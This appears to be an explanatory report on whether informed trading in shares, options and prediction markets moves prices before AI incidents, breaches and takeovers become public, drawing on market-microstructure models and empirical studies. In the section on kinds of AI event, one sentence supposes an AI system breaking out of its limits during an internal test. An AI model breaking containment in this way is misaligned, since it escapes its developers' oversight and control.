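# Informed trading as early warning: how far ahead of disclosure prices move, and what that means for AI incidents

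## How a price can reveal an event before it is announced

Informed trading is trading, legally or not, on information that the public does not yet have. Informed traders are usually insiders, who have the information through a job, a duty or a personal connection. A banker working on a takeover can buy the target's shares before the bid becomes public, and a soldier who has read an order can bet on the date of an attack. These purchases push prices up, so a price sometimes starts to move before the news that explains it.

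Some readers already treat price moves as warnings. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) notes that Dow Jones has announced it will display odds from the betting site Polymarket in its publications, and that an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin proposed using the odds as leading indicators of security threats. AI developers also have secrets, such as unreleased models, intrusions into their systems and tests that went wrong. If people who know these secrets trade on them, outsiders might learn something from the price. How much they could learn, and how early, depends on how prices form and on what counts as a warning.

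### Share prices

On many exchanges a dealer will trade with anyone, buying at one price, the bid, and selling at a slightly higher one, the ask. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) works out how a dealer should set the two prices when some customers know more than the dealer, who cannot tell which ones. The dealer loses money to the informed customers and has to make it back from people who trade for ordinary reasons, such as needing cash. Because competition holds the dealer's expected profit at zero, the ask must equal the expected value of the share given that the next customer wants to buy, and the bid must equal its expected value given that the next customer wants to sell.

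A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this affects the price. A share will be worth $70 if a takeover bid is coming and $50 if not. The dealer puts the chance of a bid at 10%, so the share is worth $52 on average. One customer in five knows whether a bid is coming and trades accordingly, while the others are equally likely to buy or sell. If a bid is coming, 60% of customers buy (the informed fifth, plus half of everyone else); if not, 40% do. Each purchase therefore multiplies the odds of a bid by 60/40, or 1.5, and each sale divides them by 1.5. One purchase raises the probability from 10% to 14.3%, so the dealer has to ask $52.86. If somebody buys at that price, the next ask is $54.00. Once purchases outnumber sales by six, the dealer must value the share at about $61 and consider a bid more likely than not, despite having heard no news.

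The same arithmetic gives the rate of false alarms. Even when no bid is coming, purchases will get six ahead of sales by chance at some point in about 9% of cases, if trading goes on long enough. If 100 out of 1,000 companies have a bid on the way, that makes 79 false alarms and 100 true ones. If only one customer in fifty knows the truth, though, purchases must outnumber sales by 55 before the price passes $60.

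Real insiders also choose how fast to buy, and *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models that choice. Glosten and Milgrom show that a market can also shut down. If insiders are too numerous or know too much, there may be no pair of prices at which the dealer breaks even, and trading stops until the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way. A contract that only people with inside knowledge want to trade could therefore end up with no useful price.

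### Event-contract prices

An event contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.25 can be read as a 25% probability. Polymarket, which settles its trades on a public blockchain, says in its documentation that traders set the prices by posting offers to buy and sell in an order book. The site displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask, so a bid of $0.34 and an ask of $0.40 produce a displayed price of $0.37. If the gap is wider than ten cents, the site displays the last traded price. A new contract has no price until, for example, one person offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No, which together fund the dollar paid to the winner.

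How far an informed buyer moves the price depends on liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price much. Suppose the best bid for a Yes share is $0.10, and sellers offer 1,000 shares at $0.12, 2,000 at $0.15, 3,000 at $0.20, and more at $0.30. The site displays the midpoint between the best bid and the lowest offer, which is $0.11. A buyer takes the 6,000 cheapest shares for $1,020, which raises the displayed price to $0.20, and will collect $6,000 if the event happens. Someone acting on a hunch could have moved the price just as far with the same money. In a busier market, a purchase of that size would barely move the price, even if the buyer had inside information.

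A contract also has a deadline, so its price depends on both whether and when traders expect the event to happen. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, which Fan and colleagues call a deadline ladder. If a contract for the end of May trades at $0.15 and one for the end of December trades at $0.60, traders consider the event likely by the end of December and, if it does happen by then, see a one-in-four chance that it happens by the end of May.

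### From the event to the payout

The table below shows the six moments that matter in any case of informed trading, using an invented example. An intruder steals the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make the model work) from a laboratory. A contract that opened on 1 April at $0.05 lets traders bet on whether such a theft will become public by 30 June.

| Moment | Date in the example | Price of Yes |
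|---|---|---|
| The event occurs: the intruder copies the weights | 3 May | $0.05 |
| Someone inside learns of it: the security team finds the intrusion | 10 May | $0.05 |
| First informed trade: an engineer's friend buys | 14 May | $0.06 |
| The price moves enough for outsiders to notice | 17 May | $0.25 |
| First public report: a newspaper breaks the story and the laboratory confirms it | 19 May | $0.40 just before, $0.95 an hour later |
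| The contract resolves | 22 May | $1.00 |

The order can change, because insiders know about a planned event, such as a military strike or a product launch, before it happens. Shares have no resolution, so their sequence ends at the public report.

Lead time is the time between a readable market signal and the first public report. In the example it is two days, from 17 to 19 May. Weather forecasters measure it differently. For a flash flood, according to the National Academies, they count from the issue of the warning to the flood. That measure makes no sense for a theft that took place two weeks before anyone outside heard of it, where a price gives outsiders time ahead of the news.

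Other choices of start and end give very different numbers for the same theft:

| Counting from | Days to first public report | Days to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inside learns (10 May) | 9 | 12 |
| First informed trade (14 May) | 5 | 8 |
| Price reaches $0.25 (17 May) | 2 | 5 |
| Price reaches $0.50 (19 May, after the report) | none | 3 |

A journalist could truthfully write that "the market knew" eight days ahead, even though a reader who waited for a price of $0.50 before acting would have had no warning.

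The end point is hard to date in real research too. On Polymarket, someone has to propose an outcome and others have time to dispute it, so a contract resolves after the event, with a delay unrelated to when the news broke. Fan and colleagues therefore date each event by the first Web report that satisfies the contract's rule. When they had an AI agent search twice for the earliest report of each event, the two searches gave times within five minutes of each other only about half the time. An error of an hour or two matters little for a claimed lead time of several days, but it could erase one of forty minutes.

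Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, measures the share of the price move that came before the news:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{news}) - p(\text{open})}{p(\text{resolution}) - p(\text{open})}$$

For the invented theft this gives (0.40 − 0.05)/(1.00 − 0.05), or 37%. Nechepurenko could not recover news times for most contracts, so a pilot study used the moment 24 hours before resolution instead. In the example, that moment falls on 21 May, two days after the newspaper story. If the price had reached $0.97 by then, the score would be 97%, and an ordinary reaction to the news would look like a large leak. In the pilot, scores calculated this way did not distinguish contracts decided by an event from a matched control group. Any figure for how far ahead a market moved should therefore be reported with its two end points.

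### A signal or a clue

The friend's purchase on 14 May was public immediately, because Polymarket's trades are recorded on an open blockchain, but it was one purchase among many. Months later an investigator might connect the friend to the engineer, and everyone could then see that the trade was informed. Knowing that the trade came five days before the newspaper story would help a prosecutor, but it would be too late to serve as a warning.

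Much of the evidence on informed trading becomes available only after the event. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets for suspicious bets, using five signs: two measures of bet size, how long before the event the bet was placed, how one-sided the trader's bets were, and whether the trader made a profit. The timing and profit can't be known until the event has happened, so the screen is a reasonable tool for finding past misconduct, but an outsider cannot run it on a market that is still open. In one of their cases, an account placed its first bet on a US strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a probability of only 17%.

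A signal counts as a warning only if an outsider can recognize it at the time, using a rule fixed beforehand and without knowing the outcome. A price of $0.25 or more meets this test. A pattern in the trades might too, such as a burst of buying by brand-new wallets (pseudonymous blockchain accounts), and Nechepurenko's project aims to detect such patterns while a market is still open. Any evaluation of a rule based on these bursts must also count the ones that no event followed.

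Insiders make this harder by hiding their trades. Ahern (2018), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, collected 410 insider-trading events from US legal cases, which record when the information was passed on and when the insiders traded. He checked whether standard statistical measures of informed trading, such as a widening gap between bid and ask, detected those trades. Taken at face value, none did. Insiders who could wait had traded on busy days, when their orders were hard to see. The measures worked mainly when the information was about to expire and insiders had to hurry. The sample may be biased because court cases cover only people who got caught. But Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), in *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?*, found something similar among investors who were legally building up large stakes in companies. The usual measures indicated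 less informed trading when those investors bought most aggressively.

### Recall and precision

A rule that turns prices into warnings can fail by staying silent before an event or by raising an alarm before nothing. Recall is the share of events that happened for which the market had given a warning. Precision is the share of warnings that the event then followed. Take 1,000 invented contracts, and count a price of $0.50 or more, one day before the first report or the deadline, as a warning:

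| | Event happened | Event did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| No warning | 70 | 870 | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The prices were on the right side of $0.50 for 900 of the 1,000 questions, so the market was 90% accurate. Answering "no" to every question would have been just as accurate. The market's recall was 30%, because prices were above $0.50 for only 30 of the 100 events that happened. Its precision was 50%, because only 30 of the 60 events it rated likely happened.

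When events are rare, a forecaster can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy. In 1884 John Finley, a US Army sergeant, claimed accuracy above 95% for his tornado forecasts. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, reports that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, but he caught only 28 of 51 tornadoes, and 72 of his 100 tornado warnings were false. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%. Fan and colleagues report that Polymarket advertised an accuracy of 90.4% one month before resolution, while 74% of its settled yes-or-no markets ended in No. Its prices therefore did better than always forecasting "no", but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well they predicted the events that did happen. For unscheduled geopolitical events, recall (the share of actual events that were forecast) was 56% one day ahead.

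Lowering the threshold catches more events and raises more false alarms. If a warning at $0.20 in the invented market caught 60 of the 100 events and gave 240 false alarms, recall would double to 60%, precision would fall to 20% and accuracy would drop to 72%. Some users would prefer this market even though its accuracy, the measure usually advertised, is worse. The US National Weather Service, in *Verification* (2022), accepts deliberate over-forecasting of a rare event when a miss has serious consequences, as with fog at airports. A company that responds to warnings by checking its access logs might tolerate four false alarms for every true one, while a company that responds by shutting down a service might not.

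### Three kinds of AI event

The AI events considered here are accidents, capability jumps and security breaches. They differ in who knows first and how long those people know before the announcement, and both limit any warning a price could give.

How long insiders have to trade on an AI accident depends on where it happens. When a system harms people in the outside world, the victims and bystanders know at once and a report may follow within hours, so few people have time to trade. If a system breaks out of its limits during a test inside a laboratory, perhaps a few dozen employees know, and the public may learn of it weeks later or never. The bigger obstacle may be that there are no contracts on accidents nobody has thought of. The magazine Asterisk (2026) reviewed the questions on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi and concluded that they help people monitor known risks but do not detect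 new ones, because a story must already be large to attract enough traders. The AI contracts it found, a few dozen with $25 million in volume, were mostly about which laboratory would have the top model on a given date.

The intruder is the first to know about a security breach and may know months before the victim does. An intruder can profit without an event contract, for instance by buying put options, which gain value when the victim's share price falls. Once the victim finds the breach, its security staff, outside investigators and lawyers also learn of it before customers do.

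Capability jumps, sudden rises in AI abilities that a laboratory sees before the public does, probably give the most people the most time to trade before an announcement. Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, in a *System Card* (2026) that reported a "striking leap" on many tests. It had opened an early version to internal use on February 24, 42 days earlier, and the people who trained and reviewed the model must have known even earlier. Six weeks is enough time for prices to move well ahead of an announcement, but it also lets an insider do what Ahern's patient traders did and buy a little at a time on busy days, when their purchases hardly move the price.

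## Company takeovers and stolen announcements

Insiders can hide their trades, but their buying still moves prices. How quickly prices move depends partly on how long insiders expect the secret to last. Most of the evidence comes from shares, because companies announce thousands of takeovers and earnings reports at recorded times, and the news often moves the price a lot.

### An insider who knows the date

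Kyle models a single insider who knows when some news will come out and what a share will be worth afterwards. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Dealers see only the sum of everyone's orders and set the price at their best estimate of the share's value, given all the orders so far.

If the insider buys everything at once, the dealers see a surge and charge more for the whole order. An insider who gets only one chance to trade therefore buys an amount that moves the price, on average, halfway to the true value. With many chances to trade, the insider buys in small pieces and expects to earn twice as much. The best rate of buying at any moment is proportional to the gap between the true value and the current price, divided by the time left. The dealers, for their part, raise the price by a fixed amount for each extra share that people buy. Together these two rules make the expected price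 close the gap in a straight line:

$$\text{expected price after } t \text{ days} = p_0 + \frac{t}{T}\,(v - p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting price, $v$ the value the insider knows and $T$ the number of days until the news. Suppose a share trades at $100, the insider knows it is worth $140, and the news is 20 trading days away. The expected price is $110 after five days, $120 after ten and $138 after nineteen.

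Noise traders make the actual price wander around that line. If the dealers initially valued the share at $100, with a standard deviation of $20, the price on day ten will be between $110 and $130 about two-thirds of the time.

An outsider who sees $120 on day ten knows much less than the insider. The dealers' uncertainty has shrunk from $20 to about $14. The true value is as likely to be below $120 as above it, and there is still an 8% chance that it is under $100. Kyle points out that the price seems to the dealers to have no drift, although the insider knows where it will end up. So the rise makes good news more likely but gives no reason to expect a further rise.

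The amount of ordinary trading does not change how fast the price closes the gap, because if noise traders double their orders, the insider can buy twice as much and stay equally well hidden. This holds only for an insider who has unlimited money and does not fear losing it.

### An insider who does not know the date

Many secrets have no scheduled end. In the invented theft of model weights, the engineer's friend could not know when a newspaper would get the story. *Insider Trading With a Random Deadline* (Caldentey and Stacchetti, 2010) models an insider in that position, where the news has the same chance of breaking each day however long the secret has lasted. Kyle's insider trades frantically as the deadline approaches. An earlier version of the paper, *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* (Caldentey and Stacchetti, 2007), explains that this rush disappears when there is no known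 deadline.

In their model, the insider lets the information out gradually, and the price reaches the true value by a certain time if the news has not broken. After that, the insider keeps receiving updates on the changing value and trades on each one at once and in large volume. Çetin (2016) examines a simpler case, in which the value is fixed and only the date is unknown. There, the insider's decisions depend on the current price and not on how much time has passed.

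Researchers rarely know when a trader received private information, so these models are hard to test. A fault at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, made a test possible. A contractor sent companies' filings to about forty subscribers, who paid roughly $15,000 a year, and the SEC was supposed to post them on its public website at the same time. But the website lagged by a few seconds to several minutes, depending partly on how busy the servers were and otherwise at random.

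Jackson, Jiang and Mitts (2014), in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, recorded both times for 42,619 filings between June and October 2014. The median head start was 26 seconds, and the middle half ranged from 7 to 172 seconds. The share traded during the head start in only 3,394 cases (8%). When a filing moved the share by more than 2% by the next day's close, the price jumped slightly in the first second and then hardly moved for about 100 seconds. It took five to six minutes to make half of its eventual move. Either the subscribers needed time to read the filings, or the dealers needed time to notice that they were trading with people who had read them.

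The subscribers could not know how long a particular delay would last, but they could guess from the time of day, since delays were longest just after the market closed at 4 p.m. In *Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information*, the published version of the study, Bolandnazar, Jackson and colleagues (2020) found that when subscribers could expect a longer delay, they traded less and waited longer before their first trade, and prices adjusted to the news more slowly. This fits the models, in which insiders trade more slowly when they expect to have more time.

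Slower trading need not mean less warning. In Kyle's model, the price has moved halfway to the value implied by the secret when half the time has passed, whether the secret lasts a minute or a month. But real shares also move every day for unrelated reasons, and a $20 rise is much harder to tell apart from those movements when it is spread over a month than when it happens in a minute.

A 26-second warning would have been too short for outsiders to use anyway. A companion study by Rogers, Skinner and Zechman (2017) of one type of filing, in which executives and large shareholders report their own trades, found that prices reacted about 30 seconds before public posting. Jackson and colleagues found that when the delay had been longer than 100 seconds, 20% to 30% of the price move after public posting reversed over the next four days. Some investors had apparently lost money by trading on the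 filing as if it were new, not knowing that the price had already moved.

### Earnings stolen from newswires

Companies usually send an earnings report to a newswire hours before the evening release. From 2010 to 2015, hackers broke into the three largest newswires, read the reports in advance and sold them to traders, who made more than $100 million. The hackers gained and lost access to each newswire at different times, so *Price revelation from insider trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2022) could compare announcements that the hackers could read with announcements that they could not.

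On average, the hackers' trading put 15% more of the news into prices before publication. The researchers measured this by how strongly share prices reacted overnight to an earnings surprise, the difference between actual earnings and analysts' forecasts. A surprise that normally moves a share by 10% overnight would move it by about 8.5% when the hackers had access. By the end of the next trading day, the total reaction was the same with or without hacker access, according to a summary of the work by Akey and colleagues, so the other 1.5 points had come during the previous afternoon.

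The 15% is an average over every report the hackers could have read, including many they probably ignored. In lecture slides from 2026, Akey and colleagues reported an effect of up to 50% for the events that the SEC listed in its cases. That figure may be too high for insider trading in general, because the SEC found suspects partly by searching for unusual price moves before announcements. It was therefore less likely to notice cases in which the price barely moved.

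In two of the cases, an onlooker might have noticed little in the share price while the traders were active. Shares in Align Technology traded between $43 and $46 on 17 October 2013, while the traders were buying, and closed at $57.98 the next day. Shares in Edwards Lifesciences traded between about $82 and $86 on 23 April 2013, while the traders were betting on a fall, and closed at $64.60 the next day.

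The pattern was easier to see across many companies. In Akey and colleagues' 2019 draft, afternoon price moves predicted the surprise in the coming announcement better when the hackers had access, and the increase was three times the moves' normal predictive power. Morning moves, which came before most companies had uploaded their reports, did not predict it any better. Trading volume, volatility and some measures of the gap between buying and selling prices also rose, but measures based on the imbalance between buyers and sellers did not. These traders had only an afternoon to act, and Ahern's court cases had suggested that standard measures work mainly when insiders are in a hurry.

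Even so, outsiders would have found a price move easier to interpret here than with most secrets. Everybody knew that an earnings report was due that evening, so they only had to infer whether the news was good or bad. Before an unscheduled event, they would also have to infer that news was coming at all.

The traders also preferred large companies whose shares were cheap to trade, and announcements with big surprises and text that agreed with the numbers. In the 2019 draft, the effect on prices appeared only for companies with forecasts from at least five analysts. In smaller or more ambiguous cases, the stolen information had no visible effect on prices.

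### The run-up before a takeover

A takeover bid gives insiders more time, because preparations can last for months. There is also a lot to gain, because the bidder usually offers well above the market price. In *Merger Announcements and Insider Trading Activity*, Keown and Pinkerton (1981) followed the daily share prices of 194 companies acquired between 1975 and 1978. They wrote to each company to ask when it had first announced the merger. For each day they calculated the abnormal return, which is the share's return minus the return expected from the movement of the whole market. They then averaged the abnormal returns across companies and summed the daily averages.

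| Trading days before the announcement | Cumulative abnormal return | Targets with a positive abnormal return that day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0% | 46% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 51% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 56% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 64% |
| 0 (announcement) | 25.3% | 84% |

About half of the total gain therefore came in the run-up before the announcement, and about half of the run-up came in the last four days. Trading volume also rose, averaging 247% more in the final week than three months earlier.

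The average curve is much smoother than any single company's. On the day before the announcement, when the average run-up was steepest, 36% of the targets did no better than the market model predicted. Keown and Pinkerton also tested whether each company's good and bad days over the last 12 days came in a non-random order. Only 22 of the 194 companies showed such an order at the 2% level, where chance alone would produce about four, so someone watching a single company would usually have seen nothing conclusive.

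The curve is also steeper at the end than Kyle's straight line. One reason may be that a takeover has many insiders, and their number grows. J. William Robinson, whose firm solicited shareholders' votes in takeover fights, described how a handful of people at the start grows to include directors, law firms, bankers, public relations people, printers and everyone's secretaries. Insiders with the same information also compete. In a model by Holden and Subrahmanyam, which Caldentey and Stacchetti describe, this competition drives the price to the true value almost at once, because each insider would lose by waiting while others buy.

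Run-ups in later decades seem to have been smaller. For deals between 1981 and 2011, *What Causes the Target Stock Price Run-Up Prior to M&A Announcements?* puts about a third of the target's total price rise before the announcement.

### Who was buying

Keown and Pinkerton concluded that people were trading on inside information on a large scale. They inferred that friends, relatives and other third parties did most of the buying, rather than the executives, directors and large shareholders who must report their trades to the SEC. At 76% of the companies, none of these insiders bought or sold on the open market in the month before the announcement.

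*An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading* (Meulbroek, 1992) had better evidence, because SEC records showed which days insiders had traded on. The abnormal return on those days averaged 3%. Almost half of the run-up before takeovers happened on them, and the rest on days when no known insider traded. Some of the rise on insider trading days would have happened anyway, and prosecuted cases may not be typical, so "almost half" is only a rough measure of the insiders' effect.

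Court cases provide most of the evidence of how information passes from company insiders to traders. Ahern found earlier that tips travel along strong social ties, and Akey and colleagues found the same pattern among buyers of stolen earnings reports. The people US authorities arrested or charged included a man, his brother, his son and a cousin, along with a business partner, an accountant and a Baptist pastor. Many traded through personal accounts at ordinary brokers. Their social ties later helped investigators link the accounts.

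People who receive a tip often trade on it quickly. Heitzman and Klasa used disclosures that the SEC requires from merging companies to date when new private information about a deal arose, and found that informed investors traded on it immediately, in both shares and options. Akey and colleagues cite a study by Kacperczyk and Pagnotta of 453 SEC investigations, in which almost 70% of insiders did not split up their trades as the insider in Kyle's model would. Those who did tended to have weaker information or face greater legal risk. This haste helps outsiders a little, because one large order is easier to notice than many small ones, but it also means that the price may not move until the tip reaches someone willing to trade.

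Options make insider trading more tempting. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a share trades at $50 and a call option to buy it at $55 costs $0.50. If a bid lifts the share to $70, the shareholder gains 40%, while the option is worth $15, thirty times what it cost. Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam showed that insiders in the United States trade options before merger announcements. Using Finnish trading data, *Insider trading with options* (Vacca, 2026) found that some rank-and-file employees bought options on their own employer's shares, and that the shares then did about 0.6% better than expected over a week.

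Still, a run-up can have innocent causes. Newspapers and analysts speculate about which company will be taken over next, and a bidder may quietly buy a stake in the target before making an offer. *Market Manifestation Of Nonpublic Information* (Haw, Pastena and Lilien, 1990) tested whether public rumors and disclosed purchases of small blocks of shares could explain the run-up. It looked only at the period before the earliest disclosure related to the acquisition, and still found substantial market activity. The study of deals from 1981 to 2011 tested whether the run-up came from investors anticipating mergers, bidders buying stakes, or insiders making trades that they reported. None of these seemed to explain the run-up, which was larger when the media paid less attention to insider trading.

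The prosecutions around Galleon, a hedge fund at the center of a large insider trading case, provide another kind of test. If fear of prosecution reduces run-ups, illegal trading must have caused some of them. According to *Impact of the Galleon Case on Informed Trading Before Merger Announcements*, the mean run-up fell from 5.12% to 2.84% in the 26 months after the case began, so more than half of it remained. Markets and mergers also changed in other ways during those years, so the prosecutions may not explain the whole drop.

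Insiders are therefore probably responsible for a good part of the average run-up, but a run-up at one company doesn't show who was buying. If the price rose because a newspaper had already speculated about a bid, the rise gave outsiders no warning beyond what they could have read. Keown and Pinkerton counted back from the date on which each company said it had first announced the merger, so they would have included a rise caused by an earlier press rumor in the run-up. Some of the apparent lead time may have been a delay in the official announcement.

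### Price rises that no bid followed

Takeover studies give some idea of recall. Benefits Canada (2007) cites research from August 2006 that found suspicious trading before the announcement at 41% of US takeover targets, so it found none at the other 59%, even in hindsight. The studies provide almost no information about precision, because Keown and Pinkerton, like others who study run-ups, started with companies that received a bid and looked backwards. Measuring how often similar rises were not followed by a bid would require starting with all companies whose shares rose in the same way, and none of the studies described here did that.

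A rough calculation, with partly invented numbers, suggests how the answer might look. Take 10,000 companies, of which 5% receive a bid in a year. In any period of 25 trading days, a tenth of a year, 50 will receive one. Suppose that the price of an ordinary share strays from the market by 2.5% on a typical day, which adds up to about 12.5% over 25 days, and that shares of companies about to receive a bid do the same but rise by an extra 13%, as in Keown and Pinkerton's sample. If returns follow a bell curve, two possible alarm levels would perform as follows:

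| Alarm if the share beats the market by | Bids with an alarm beforehand (of 50) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 25 | about 1,480 | 1.7% |
| 30% | 4 | about 80 | 5% |

The lower level catches half of the bids but raises nearly sixty false alarms for each one it catches. The higher one misses more than nine bids in ten, and 95% of its alarms are still false. Real share prices make extreme moves more often than a bell curve predicts, so the true number of false alarms at 30% would probably be larger.

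Adding trading volume or options data would improve the rule, but the improvement would have to be very large because bids are so rare in this example. Only one company in 200 receives a bid in the period, so for an alarm to be right half the time, the pattern that triggers it must be about 200 times as common before bids as at other times. A 13% price rise is a little over three times as common before bids, and a 30% rise is about eleven times as common.

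## Data breaches

Companies are usually glad to announce a takeover, but they may want to keep a data breach quiet. People who trade on the secret expect the share price to fall, so they sell shares or buy put options.

### From the intrusion to the announcement

A data breach begins when an intruder gets into a company's systems and copies data, such as customers' names and card numbers. The company discovers the intrusion, sometimes much later. Its staff and outside investigators then work out what the intruder took, and the company tells investors, customers or a regulator. *The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) cites records of 977 disclosed breaches, of which only 385 show when the company learned of the breach. In those 385 cases, companies took an average of 42 days to discover the breach and another 89 days to disclose it.

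Since 2023 the SEC has required a listed company to report a material breach within four business days of deciding that it is material, according to the law firm Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023). A breach is material if knowing about it would probably change a reasonable investor's view of the company significantly. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay". The rule has a narrow exception for national security and public safety. A company that discovers an intrusion on Monday 1 March and reasonably needs until Friday 19 March to decide that it is material has until Thursday 25 March to report it.

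Brau and colleagues studied 215 disclosed breaches at companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Only 44 first appeared in SEC filings, while 127 first appeared in reports to state attorneys general, which many states require when a breach affects enough of their residents. When intruders stole data from 30 of these companies at once through the file-transfer software MOVEit, the first companies to disclose the theft did so after four to five months, and the largest group took more than a year.

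### Put options before the announcement

Mitts and Talley (2019), in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, tested whether anyone used these delays to bet against the breached companies. They started with 4,580 breaches from 2010 to 2015, of which 145 were at listed companies. After they dropped companies with too little options trading or too few comparable competitors, about fifty breaches remained.

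They then compared the breached companies with similar ones that had announced no breach. To find these, they used each company's industry, market value, assets, income and liabilities to estimate how likely it was to be one of the breached companies, and matched companies with nearly the same estimate. The match was imperfect because making the groups alike in one respect tended to make them less alike in another. Three other ways of comparing the groups gave similar results.

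The study covers put options with an exercise price close to the current share price. It uses two measures, open interest (the number of contracts outstanding) and volume (the number that change hands). Mitts and Talley compared the two groups over the last two months before the announcement. They also checked how far each company's figures had moved from its own earlier level, between sixteen and eight months before the announcement. Their estimates are differences in logarithms, which the table converts into ratios:

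| Comparison | Open interest in puts | Volume of puts |
|---|---|---|
| Breached companies relative to similar ones, last two months | 1.4 to 2.1 times | 1.7 to 3.6 times |
| Change from own earlier level, relative to similar companies, last eight months | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |

Mitts and Talley describe their largest effects as 15% for open interest and 79% for volume, but these are percentages of an average logarithm, not of contracts. The average logarithms correspond to about 100 contracts outstanding and five traded. Even the largest effects would add only about 100 contracts outstanding and 13 traded, which are larger percentage increases than the reported ones but small numbers of contracts.

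The eight-month comparison is the weaker of the two. Mitts and Talley chose its starting point partly by looking at when the groups' trends diverged, and open interest had started to diverge somewhat earlier. The gap in volume seems to come mainly from a fall at the comparison companies rather than a rise at the breached ones.

Piccotti and Wang, who also studied options before breach announcements, found two patterns of informed trading, one starting about nine months ahead and the other about three. Put volume and open interest rose, both in absolute terms and relative to calls, while the bid-ask spread narrowed. Dealers probably noticed nothing, because in Glosten and Milgrom's model they widen the spread when they suspect informed customers. The earlier traders may have been attackers, and the later ones people who learned of the breach after the victim discovered it. Mitts and Talley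 cite research by the security company Symantec, which found that attackers exploit a flaw for about ten months on average before the victim discovers it. That would fit the nine-month pattern, and the average of 89 days between discovery and disclosure would fit the three-month one. This explanation is a guess, because neither study could identify the traders.

### Executives' own sales

Executives' trades are easier to follow because they are reported to the SEC. In *Insider Trading Ahead of Cyber Breach Announcements* (2018), Lin, Sapp, Ulmer and Parsa examined these reports for companies that announced breaches between 2011 and 2016. The announcements lowered share prices by an average of 1.44% over five days, and prices did not recover in the following month. The researchers classed a sale as routine if the same person had traded in the same calendar month three years running. They counted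 807 non-routine sales by 170 insiders in the three months before 192 breaches, which saved each insider an average of $35,017 per breach. Chief information or technology officers, who tend to learn of a breach early, saved an average of $105,780.

The calculation counts any non-routine sale before a price fall as a saving, including one by an executive who needed the money. Lin and his co-authors stress that their results do not establish anyone's intent.

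The sales clustered between about 65 and 48 days before the announcement and then shrank, whereas the run-up before a takeover is steepest in the last few days. This may be because companies, once they realize a breach is serious, forbid staff who know about it from trading.

In *Insider Trading and Disclosure*, Amir, Levi and Livne divided 192 attacks from 2010 to 2015 by how the news came out. At the 101 companies that disclosed the attack themselves, insiders did not sell unusual amounts in the 20 days before. In the 33 cases where the company kept quiet and an outsider discovered the attack, top officers sold more and more as the discovery approached. An executive has less to fear from selling if the news may never come out. The 20-day window would also have missed the cluster that Lin and his co-authors found seven to nine weeks ahead, so both results can be right.

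Insiders at an attacked company's competitors may also profit. *Profiting from Rival Firms’ Cyberattacks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes insiders who traded their own companies' shares before a competitor's attack became public. Over 180 days, they earned 4.5 percentage points more than insiders who traded after the disclosure.

### Attackers, researchers and hedgers

An attacker does not know when the company will disclose the breach, or whether it ever will. A put option that expires before the disclosure may be worthless, so an attacker who buys early may have to keep buying new ones. Mitts and Talley point out that betting against the victim is still much safer than selling stolen data, which is almost always a crime in itself.

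Security researchers can choose when to disclose a flaw. In 2016 the start-up MedSec, which said it had found a serious flaw in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, took its findings to the hedge fund Muddy Waters. The fund bet heavily against St. Jude's shares and then published the findings, and the shares fell by about 8%. Mitts and Talley think that trades of this kind are probably legal in the United States, because the traders owe the company no duty and don't spread false information. The fund decided how long to wait between trading and publishing, so it had no reason to give outsiders a long warning.

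Other buyers of put options may know nothing about a particular breach. Investors may buy puts as insurance when a company's security is visibly weak. If such companies also suffer more breaches, put buying will come before breaches even without a leak. Mitts and Talley did not match companies on security quality, though comparing each company with its own past removes any difference that stays constant.

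Fund managers also seem to reduce their exposure before breaches are announced. *Mutual Funds’ Preemptive Response to Major Cyber Attacks* (2025) covers eight very large breaches between 2012 and 2018. In the month before the announcements, actively managed funds sold more of the stocks most exposed to cyber risk across all industries, while index funds showed no significant change. The extra sales came to about $8,000 per stock per fund, and the prices of the exposed stocks did not move significantly beforehand.

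Petrova (2021), in *First the Cyberattack Hits. Then the Insider Trading*, reports that options trading before breach announcements included both bets that the stock would fall and insurance against a fall. She and her co-author Andy Naranjo found that informed trading decreased after October 2009, which they attribute to greater public attention to breaches. A warning rule based on older data might therefore work less well today.

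### Stolen data for sale

Thieves often want to sell logins and card numbers quickly, before victims change their passwords and cancel their cards. Many advertise on the dark web, sites reachable only with special software. Brau and colleagues obtained weekly counts of such offers for New York Stock Exchange companies from 2020 to early 2025. In the 24 weeks before a company disclosed a breach, offers to sell its data were about 36% more frequent than usual for that company. The offers peaked a median of 16 weeks before disclosure. During the four weeks around the peak, the gap between the bid and ask prices for the company's shares was 4.9% wider than at other times, and the estimated chance that informed traders were active was 2.3% higher.

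The researchers also wrote an alarm rule that triggers when offers exceed the company's average by more than three standard deviations in at least three of four consecutive weeks. Of the 215 disclosed breaches, 81 met this test, and their unusual activity began an average of 29 weeks before disclosure. The rule also flagged 245 episodes with no disclosed breach within a year, which the researchers call shadow breaches.

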